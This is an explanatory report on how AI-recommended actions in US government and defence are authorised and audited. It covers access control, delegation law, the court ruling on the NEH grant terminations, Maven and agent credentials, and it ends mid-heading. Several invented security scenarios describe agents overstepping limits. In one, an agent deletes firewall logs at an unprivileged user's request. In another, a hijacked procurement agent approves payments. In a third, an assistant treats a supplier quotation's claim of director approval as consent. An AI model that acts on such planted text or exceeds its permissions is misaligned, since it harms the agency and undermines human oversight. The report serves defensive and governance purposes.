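# Authorising and auditing actions recommended by AI systems in government and defence

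## What happens between an AI system's recommendation and an official act?

Government agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to suggest specific acts, such as ordering equipment, cancelling a named contract, rejecting a grant application or striking a particular building. These suggestions are called recommended actions, and they have no legal effect by themselves. A recommended action becomes an official act when a person with the necessary authority, meaning the legal or command power to take that act, decides to take it, or when a computer system carries it out under rules such a person has set.

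Most of the steps between a recommendation and an official act are office routine that predates AI. In a purchase, for example, someone looks up the contract, the purchasing software checks whether the account may place orders, a manager signs, the order goes out and a database records it. AI strains this routine because a model can produce recommendations faster than people can check them, and because some models can now take actions as well as produce text. An agent, in current usage, is a language model connected to tools (databases, email, purchasing software) that let it carry out parts of a task on its own. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that users typically give an agent a goal and leave it to choose the operations. A finished task therefore doesn't prove that the agent stayed within what the user allowed.

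### One order for laptops

In an invented example, an agency's assistant, a language model that can read the equipment inventory, recommends ordering 200 laptops from "our current supplier" at $1,100 each. If the agency places the order, it will owe $220,000. The process has six steps: output, match to an authoritative record, authorisation check, approval, execution and log entry.

The output is only text, or a short form with fields for supplier, laptop model and quantity. Anyone can redo the multiplication, but it is harder to establish whether the agency needs 200 laptops. To check that later, an auditor would want the instruction the employee typed, the inventory as it stood that day and the version of the AI model. If the agency kept only the final sentence, the auditor can see what the AI model recommended but has little evidence of the basis for it.

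When an AI system recommends an order from "our current supplier", the purchasing system has to match that phrase to the authoritative record, the database entry that the agency treats as the official description of the supplier and its contract. There may be two entries, one of them for a contract that ran out last year. Because a sensible recommendation can be matched to the wrong contract, a checker should compare the contract number on the order with the official entry field by field (company, expiry date, unit price). If software looks up the record after permitting the action, it has approved only a name, which may turn out to belong to the expired contract. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called ZTAC that identifies the target object before deciding whether to permit the action, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object.

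The next step is the authorisation check, which decides at the moment of the request whether the permissions and conditions allow the action. The purchasing software tests whether the account may create orders, whether $220,000 is under the account's ceiling (say $250,000), whether the contract is in force and whether the budget line has the money. This is probably the easiest of the six steps to verify afterwards, because anyone with the same inputs and the rule as it stood can run the decision again and should get the same answer. The check is less secure if the software makes the decision once and keeps reusing it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a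 stale "allow".

Then a designated person, here the head of procurement, gives approval by confirming that this one order may go ahead. The agency can record her name, the time, the office she held on that date and the exact text she confirmed, and an auditor can compare that text with the order that went out. Suppose someone raises the quantity to 250 after she signs. The total becomes $275,000, which is over the ceiling, and her approval does not cover the changed order. An approval can also become outdated without any wrongdoing. Zhou and Zhang note that conditions can change while an approved action is queued, for instance if a contact changes or the approver withdraws consent.

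Execution tends to leave the best outside evidence, since the supplier has its own copy of the order, an invoice and a delivery note. But if confirmation of the order never arrives, it is unclear whether the order went through. Zhou and Zhang observe that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, which here could mean ordering another 400 laptops.

The last step is an entry in the audit log, the time-ordered record of who or what requested, approved and performed each action. A useful log also has entries from every earlier step. If logging begins at execution, the log will show that a certain account ordered 200 laptops but not that a model proposed them. An auditor can look for gaps in the sequence and compare the entries with the invoice, and some techniques make later changes to a log detectable.

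### What a login or a signature proves

Authentication establishes which person or program is acting, usually with a password, smart card or digital key. It does not establish what they are authorised to do, so an agency intern can log in successfully and still have no authority to buy anything.

An official can have either authority or permission without the other. A permission is a rule in a computer system that allows an account to perform an operation on an object. A new head of procurement has authority from the day of her appointment, but she has no permission until the IT office updates her account. Her predecessor lost his authority when he moved to another department, but his account may keep the permission for months. Computer scientists often use "authority" in a sense that a lawyer would not. Zhou and Zhang, for example, use it to mean the resources that a user or program may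 access and the effects it may produce. An agent can have a great deal of authority in this sense and no legal power.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an invented example of permission without authority. An organisation lets a software-updating agent write to almost any file. A user outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this and no rule takes account of who made the request.

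An authorisation check can succeed without anyone's approval if the agency's rules require a signature only above a certain sum. A director can also approve an order on paper, and a database administrator can then enter it directly into the database table, bypassing the check. A signature, whether in ink or as a click, is evidence that someone with the right credentials confirmed the item, but not that they opened the attachment.

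A mention of approval is weaker still. The supplier's quotation might contain the line "your director has agreed to this purchase", and the assistant might go ahead because of it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source whose role entitles it to authorise one. Under that distinction, the assistant can use the price in the quotation but cannot treat the quotation as the director's consent.

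A good log does not make up for earlier failures either. A complete and accurate log can record a purchase that nobody had the authority to make. A lawful purchase may also go unrecorded if it was approved by telephone. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker uses a trusted agent's identity, so the log entries look legitimate, which delays detection.

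### Rules about who may do what

Access control consists of the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may read, change or use which objects. The simplest rules in wide use are role-based. The agency attaches permissions to a job, so anyone who becomes a purchasing officer may create orders. Attribute-based rules add conditions about the person, the object and the circumstances. For example, a purchasing officer may create an order only for her own bureau, up to $250,000, on a contract that has not expired.

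The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that static role or permission checks often miss the context in which an agent makes its decisions. This is a reason to use attribute-based checks, but they depend more heavily on data. If the expiry date in the authoritative record is wrong, an attribute-based rule will produce the wrong result every time, even though the check appears rigorous.

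Two older principles govern how an organisation grants permissions. Both appear in the catalogue of security controls maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls* summarises. Least privilege means that an account holds only the permissions its task needs. The laptop assistant needs permission to read the inventory and draft orders, but not to change a supplier's bank details. Least privilege is difficult to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance exactly what a task will need. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant can produce a report either by processing records on the organisation's own machines or by sending them to an outside service. Using the outside service requires permission to disclose the records, which permission to read them does not necessarily include.

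Separation of duties means that no single person or system may both propose and approve an action, or control all its steps. The principle comes from bookkeeping as much as from computing, and the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, includes it as "segregation of duties". An agency using AI could satisfy the principle on paper only, by letting one agent draft the laptop order and a second agent, with a separate account, approve it. If both run on the same model and read the same faulty inventory, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

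These rules work only if the software applies them. Security engineers therefore ask for complete mediation, where every protected operation passes through a check that nobody can bypass. The component that does this is called a reference monitor. NIST's requirements, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, are that it must be tamperproof, run on every request, and be small enough to analyse and test in full. NIST leaves this control out of all its standard baselines, including the one for high-impact systems, so a federal system can meet its baseline without it.

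Complete mediation is also hard to achieve around an agent because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, one action may set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. A check on the assistant's request to the purchasing system gives little protection if a maintenance script can write orders into the same database.

### Who takes the last step

Agencies put the person and the machine together in three ways, and the evidence left behind differs a good deal between them.

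In an advisory arrangement, the AI system recommends an action and a person enters it. Access controls and logs then cover only the person. The purchasing system shows an order from an employee's account, and there is a record of the model's part only if someone kept the conversation. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, cites a case from court documents. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration, used ChatGPT to flag federally funded projects as diversity initiatives, and cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system. ChatGPT needed no technical permissions for this, because a person with access to the grants could act on the flag. Limits on the chatbot's own account would not have stopped the cancellation.

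Under a prepare-and-confirm arrangement, the system fills in the action and a person confirms it. The US Defense Department is exploring pilot programmes in which AI would help draft and conclude contracts while humans remain in the process, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that about 90% of the wording in such contracts is standard. The software can record the proposal and the confirmation as separate events, which gives an auditor more evidence. But the approver starts from a finished document, so it matters how closely she reads the wording that isn't standard.

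The last possibility is to let the system act alone within preset limits. The agency might allow its assistant to reorder up to ten laptops a month without asking anyone. Someone approved that limit, perhaps a year earlier, but no one approves the individual orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an imaginary agent that manages procurement approvals and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owners evaluate those permissions only once, when they deploy it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

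One product can work in all three ways on the same day, depending on what its users have connected it to. Knowing that an agency "uses AI in procurement" is therefore not enough to establish who took the last step in a particular purchase.

### How much of this is going on

Rogelberg reports that US federal agencies disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI for 2025, 70% more than the year before. The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that 80,000 people had been using AI in December and that 1.5 million now did so "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Later that month, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office said that over 1.6 million people had used the portal (CDAO, 2026).

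Figures from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, contradict the "every day" claim. He said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel "have used" the portal and that about half a million use generative AI almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Michael's 1.5 million was almost certainly a count of people who had tried the portal at least once.

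Sources also disagree about the starting point. Mazol dates the 80,000 to January 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration, when staff were using models built in-house, whereas Michael dates it to December. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for the portal's whole life. Mazol's number may have been out of date. Growth has been very fast on any reading, but half a million regular users is the safer figure to quote, and the others are better treated as measures of reach.

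For authorisation, the number of agents matters more than the number of chat users. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports an official saying in April 2026 that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. By late June, CDAO was counting "hundreds of thousands". Many of these may be modest. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) mentions filling out travel forms as a typical repeatable task for the newly added ChatGPT. Neither count separates agents that draft text from agents that can change an official record, though only those that can change a record need permission to do it.

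The main military system is Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform. According to Defense One, all US combatant commands use it to analyse intelligence and operations data. The department is now extending it to supply chains and budgets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, and each had to correspond to a real place and fall under some commander's authority.

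## Who has the legal authority to approve the action?

A commander's authority to strike and a purchasing officer's authority to buy both come from outside the computer system. In the United States, this authority starts with the Constitution or an act of Congress and passes down through written appointments, delegations and orders. An IT administrator who gives an account permission to cancel contracts does not give anyone the legal authority to cancel them.

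Anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that the official they deal with lacks authority, and the consequences can be harsh. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local committee acting for a government insurer had told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was insurable, although the regulations excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay. A supplier who receives a well-formed order from an agency's purchasing software takes the same risk.

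### Contracts and the warrant

In US federal procurement, the authority belongs to contracting officers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, they may enter into, administer and terminate contracts, but they can bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. A written certificate of appointment, usually known as a warrant, states the limits of that authority, such as a maximum sum. The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025. Warrants remain, but agencies adopted the new text part by part, so an auditor should obtain the wording that the agency was applying on the date of the order.

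In the laptop example, the head of procurement needs a warrant that covers $220,000. If a director without a warrant clicks "approve", the purchasing system may accept the click, but the director has made an unauthorised commitment. An official who does have the authority can sometimes ratify it later. An AI agent cannot hold a warrant, since under the FAR, agencies choose contracting officers for their experience, judgment and character. But the Defense Logistics Agency has for years let software evaluate quotations and award small orders under rules set in advance. The legal question is whether a contracting officer with a sufficient warrant is responsible for those rules.

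A second limit concerns inherently governmental functions, which the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines as those so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. These include binding the United States by contract, and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's Policy Letter 11-01 (2011) lists awarding and terminating contracts as examples. Contractors may still gather information and propose options, unless their work comes so close to a finished decision that it pre-empts the official's judgment.

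The guidance was written about contractors' staff, and how far it applies to contractors' software is unsettled. Still, the pre-emption test suits AI recommendations rather well. It could reasonably be applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs' use of an AI tool to flag contracts for cancellation.

### The humanities grants

The most thorough court ruling on these questions so far concerns grants. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The museum heating grant that DOGE cancelled with ChatGPT's help was one of them. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal district judge in New York, held the whole operation unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). She decided the case without a trial, on evidence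 she considered undisputed.

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must normally wait for advice from a council that includes 26 private citizens. NEH had rarely ended a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases.

Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. They passed the ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) who had never worked in government or administered grants before. For the grants marked "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions and asked the same question about each, "Does the following relate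 at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never looked at the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitisation of old Boston Pops broadcasts and a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a discussion series involving veterans in west Texas. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE labelled as DEI and terminated for that reason alone. DOGE's cancellation lists had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

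Michael McDonald, the acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, and Fox sent them from an email account outside NEH. Each ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", which McDonald had not typed; he had only allowed DOGE to use his name. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) describes the notices as "signed by the NEH chairperson", and an auditor who had only the letters would have concluded the same.

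McMahon held that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, because Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants and an executive order could not do so instead. In another case, the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". In this one, they argued that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf" and rejected that argument, partly because he could not explain why some grants had survived.

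This holding does not depend on the use of ChatGPT, and would presumably have been the same if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application carefully. McMahon also found that the statute does not allow a new administration to withdraw grants en masse because it dislikes them, so it would not have been enough for McDonald to make the decisions himself.

The constitutional holdings are separate and would also restrain a properly authorised chair. McMahon found that the terminations violated the First Amendment because they penalised grantees for views that DOGE associated with DEI and for a perceived link to the Biden administration. She also found that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as criteria.

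The use of AI mattered here because the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination had come from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so she would not treat ChatGPT and the government as separate actors. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had done "any meaningful review" of the rationales. The government could not name one grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

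Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the ruling sets an important precedent that using AI does not excuse unconstitutional conduct. That is fair, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges. McMahon also did not decide whether the process was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground for challenging an agency's careless reasoning. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an authorised official may use a chatbot to screen grants on lawful criteria.

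The result on authority depended heavily on access to documents. When McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations in July 2025, she did not think the plaintiffs had shown they were likely to win on this point. The government's first official record contained 27 documents and nothing about ChatGPT. After she ordered the government to supplement the record, it produced about 3,700 more. These documents and sworn testimony showed who had selected the grants and how.

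McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices and not to reassign the money because of them, but she did not require immediate payment. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and must comply with the ruling in the meantime. NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The plaintiffs have also appealed, but ACLS (2026) says their appeal concerns closed offices and eliminated programmes, not the grants.

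### Delegation, and whether an output is a decision

McDonald could lawfully have had help. The person named in a statute seldom does all the work, and courts have had to decide how much of it others may do.

English law generally allows civil servants to exercise powers given to their minister. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer objected to the wartime requisition of its factory because an assistant secretary, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The principle does not apply where Parliament requires the minister to decide personally.

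American courts pay more attention to whether the delegate works for the agency. In *US Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it. An agency that handed its final decisions to a technology company would risk breaking this rule, whether the company used people or a model to make them.

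The *Carltona* principle does not fit software well, because it relies on an official whom the minister can instruct and hold responsible. The UK Parliament addressed this problem for benefits decisions in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament's decision to legislate suggests, but does not prove, that *Carltona* alone does not cover machines.

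Australian judges have asked whether an automated output is a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template system, which generated a letter to Mr Pintarich. The letter led him to believe that about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest, and he paid. The tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that nobody had decided to waive it. They thought a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the officer had never considered a waiver. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the law had to adapt to automation, and that officials should not be able to disown a letter that looked like a decision on the basis of what they had privately been thinking.

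The majority's rule protects the treasury from errors in a letter template, but it leaves citizens worse off. If an automated letter is not a decision, the recipient cannot rely on it and may also have nothing to challenge in court. Some Australian statutes, including the Migration Act, avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the responsible minister's decision. In the NEH case, the two elements the majority required, a conclusion and its outward expression, were both present but were split between different people. Fox and Cavanaugh reached the conclusions, which were expressed in McDonald's name.

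In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders. However, the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The most natural reading is that Diella holds no legal office, despite its title.

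Albanian procurement law leaves awards to the contracting authorities, meaning the ministries, municipalities and other bodies doing the buying. The English and Australian doctrines do not bind an Albanian court, but both make it important to find out, for any given tender, which official at that body signed the award and whether he or she could have refused. If there was such an official, Diella was only an adviser, despite its title. If not, a losing bidder would have a promising case, because the only minister the software could have acted for under *Carltona* is Rama, and under *Pintarich* there may have been no decision.

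### Authority to use force

By statute, the US military chain of command normally runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, who direct forces in a region or for a particular function. These commanders delegate engagement authority, the power to order an attack on a target, to subordinates. Rules of engagement attach conditions to that authority and can reserve certain targets for a more senior officer, such as those where planners expect many civilian deaths. An analyst who can mark a building "approved" in Maven may have no engagement authority. An auditor therefore needs to know what delegation was in force when a strike was approved, as well as who approved it.

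The main US policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean approving each shot. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that those who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

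The 2023 text of the directive probably does not cover stand-alone software that only recommends targets. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can select and engage (that is, attack) targets without further input from an operator. Software that only lists a building as a possible target for an officer to consider does not engage anything. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected but may point out potential targets to the operator. Software that recommends targets is therefore covered if it is built into such a weapon. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a planning platform such as Maven seems to fall into that category. Even semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding.

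Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that this focus on drones and munitions is out of date. They point out that the directive's test concerns what a system does, so software that assigns targets and determines when to strike can meet it without being a munition. They want the definition to cover any such agent explicitly. Their proposed wording still requires the agent to act without further human intervention, which would exclude software that recommends an action and waits for a human to approve it. But they also write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would be in scope, which is much broader. Anyone revising the definition would have to choose between the two.

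President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). He gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews afterwards. For any later strike, an auditor should first establish which text applied on the day. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the 2023 version as lacking specific testing protocols for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on a definition in international law.

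Under the law of war, a commander who acts on a recommendation from software outside the directive must still take feasible precautions to verify the target. NSPM-11 also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for its bans on ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

### General rules on human oversight

US civilian agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, trained human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that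 cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Whether these rules would have applied to Fox's spreadsheet is debatable. ChatGPT's answers were plainly a main basis for ending grants, but an agency could argue that a museum's funding is not a matter of rights or safety. The memorandum also does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a separate policy for those systems.

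Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has a more detailed oversight rule, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A trained clerk who is not allowed to refuse a recommendation lacks that authority and so does not meet the standard.

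The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about people's eligibility for essential public benefits. It does not include public procurement or research grants as such, so a European version of the laptop order or the NEH terminations would not normally come under Article 14. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The exclusion no longer applies if a civilian agency later uses a military system for ordinary administration.

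Under the original timetable, the duties for listed high-risk uses were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would delay them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether Article 14 binds a particular agency today depends on that amendment.

### A vendor's terms of use

A software company's licence terms can forbid a use that the law permits, but they do not remove anyone's legal authority. If a commander used a model in breach of its licence to help plan a strike, whether the strike was lawful would still depend on the law of war, and the company could only seek remedies under the contract. If the company also trains the model to refuse requests that a term forbids, the term works much like a technical permission.

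Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the Pentagon have been fighting over such limits in court. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

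Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale lawmakers did not anticipate. It says the government punished it for taking this position. The government maintains that officials and commanders, who answer to the public, should decide which lawful uses to make of a tool. It also regards a supplier that can influence a model after delivery as a danger to operations. Bondar and Mande make a related argument that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, because they think it should not be exposed to "CEO-level decisions".

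A written limit that both parties know about before signing poses a different risk from a supplier's ability to change a model already in service. The department could plan around the limit by buying another product. However, it could reasonably object that it cannot plan for the possibility that the supplier and the commander will interpret the limit differently during an operation.

Courts have reached opposite results on two designations of Anthropic, and both results can stand for now because the designations rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, made by the Pentagon, by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's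 ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as ordering agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. In Small Wars Journal's narrower summary, termination follows a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum, and agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. Contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Vendors' terms are therefore likely to restrict national security work less than before. Auditors in any agency should ask for the signed contract, because its negotiated terms may differ from the usage policy on the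 company's website.

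## How is a permission check attached to a recommended action?

Software can enforce the legal authority set out in warrants, statutes and orders only after someone has translated it into permissions. An AI agent complicates this because it acts for an official but has no legal authority of its own. Suppose an official may spend a total of $50,000 on equipment this year and asks an agent to replace 40 worn-out laptops. The agent recommends buying 40 of a suitable model at $1,150 each, which comes to $46,000.

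In a well-built system, the agent logs in under its own identity and uses a limited, short-lived permission from the official. It submits the recommendation as a structured request, with separate fields for the contract, the quantity and the price. A policy engine, a program separate from the AI model, checks the request against the agency's rules. An enforcement point, usually part of the purchasing system, then places the order or refuses it.

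### An identity and a credential for the agent

Many agents act through a person's account. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe people who share their credentials with agents, and agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account. The log then shows the agent's actions as the employee's, and she may be unable to prove otherwise. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that an agent should be able to act only if a user has delegated authority to it. If an agency follows both rules, its log can show that agent 12 ordered the laptops on behalf of a named official.

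The official delegates authority to the agent with a token, a piece of signed data that the agent presents with each request. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program access to some of her data or functions without revealing her password. The token lists what the program may do and when the permission ends. A simpler alternative is an API key, a string of characters that may work for months and can be used by anyone who obtains it. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that people often leave such keys unprotected in logs and configuration files. They favour tokens that expire quickly, permit little and work only with the intended service. Some protocols also tie a token to a cryptographic key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. For the laptops, the token might last 15 minutes and work only with the purchasing system.

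Keeping the purchasing credential away from the agent is safer still. The agent sends its request to a custodian, a separate program that holds the credential and uses it only for requests that pass the check. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems, MiniScope and SUDP, that work in roughly this way.

Ordinary practice falls well short of this. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. About 41% offered tools without authentication. Researchers tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Anyone could reach these servers remotely, so the figures may not hold for an agency's internal systems.

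### From a sentence to a decision

Software cannot check a request such as "order the laptops from our usual supplier", so the agent has to fill in a form. The operation is "create order", and the object is contract 0417, identified by its number in the authoritative record. The parameters are 40 laptops of a particular model, a price of $1,150 each and a delivery address. The form also includes a purpose, "replace worn-out laptops", and the names of the agent and the official. A simple program can reject a form with no contract number, or with a quantity of minus 40, before the policy engine applies any rules.

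The purpose field is the hardest to rely on. If the AI model writes it, the same phrase could appear on an order that nobody needs. The field is more useful if the official supplies it. In Wei and Xiong's design, the agent receives a signed permission for one named task before it starts work, and the software checks every later request against that permission.

The policy engine belongs outside the AI model because the model reads quotations, emails and web pages, any of which may contain text that misleads it. The engine needs only the form, the rules and official records such as the contract's expiry date. Security engineers also separate the engine from the enforcement point, so that an agency can keep one set of rules for many applications. Fisher and Galluzzo's post for NIST mentions AuthZEN, a specification that gives applications a standard way to send a request to an outside engine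 and receive its decision.

Restrictions can disappear between these programs even when each of them works correctly. Suppose the official permits 40 laptops on contract 0417. The agent's token permits it to "create orders", because the token's format has no field for quantities. The purchasing system then checks that the token is genuine, but nothing stops the agent from ordering 400. Wei and Xiong describe the same loss with an email, where permission to send one summary to one person becomes permission to send mail.

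Two newer specifications address this problem. Rich Authorization Requests let a token carry the details of a particular transaction. Transaction Tokens are meant to pass the original limits along a chain of people and agents. Both help only if the purchasing system reads and applies the extra details.

### Conditions on database objects

Operational data platforms attach checks to records that represent real things. Palantir, which builds Maven, calls its layer of such records the Ontology. Users change a record, called an object, through an "action type", a predefined change such as assigning a different aircraft to a flight.

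In the example in Palantir's *Submission criteria*, an airline allows that change only if the user belongs to the group of flight controllers and the aircraft is in operation. The software checks both conditions when the user submits the action, and blocks it if either fails. The person who sets up the action can also write the message that users see when it is blocked. An agency could likewise restrict a "create order" action to members of the contracting officers' group, contracts still in force and totals of $50,000 or less.

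Each action type has its own criteria, so a strict rule on "create order" does not affect another action type, such as "amend order", that changes the same record. An auditor should ask about every action type that can change an order, not just the one staff normally use.

According to Palantir's *Permissions*, new object types accept changes only through actions by default. Someone submitting an action must be able to view the data and pass the criteria but does not need general permission to edit the data, so the criteria matter more. An administrator can allow other ways to make changes, such as direct edits, but Palantir advises against this because users would need broader access to the data. The page for configuring an action does not show the permissions on the underlying objects, so whoever sets up the action has to check them separately.

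Actions can have effects outside the database. Palantir's *Explore other action types* lists examples such as calling an external system and notifying users. If the criteria fail, the software does not trigger these effects. However, a change may still go through when a notification fails, so a missing email is poor evidence that no change was made.

An AI agent can use the same actions. According to a reply to AryanThadani02's question on Palantir's user forum, *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a builder can set an agent's action to "Automatic" or "Manual". In manual mode, the agent fills in the fields and asks the user to confirm. This setting determines whether the agent only prepares an order or also places it, so an auditor would want to know who changed it and when. The documentation describes what customers can configure but doesn't show what conditions any agency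 or military command has set.

### Approval for one exact order

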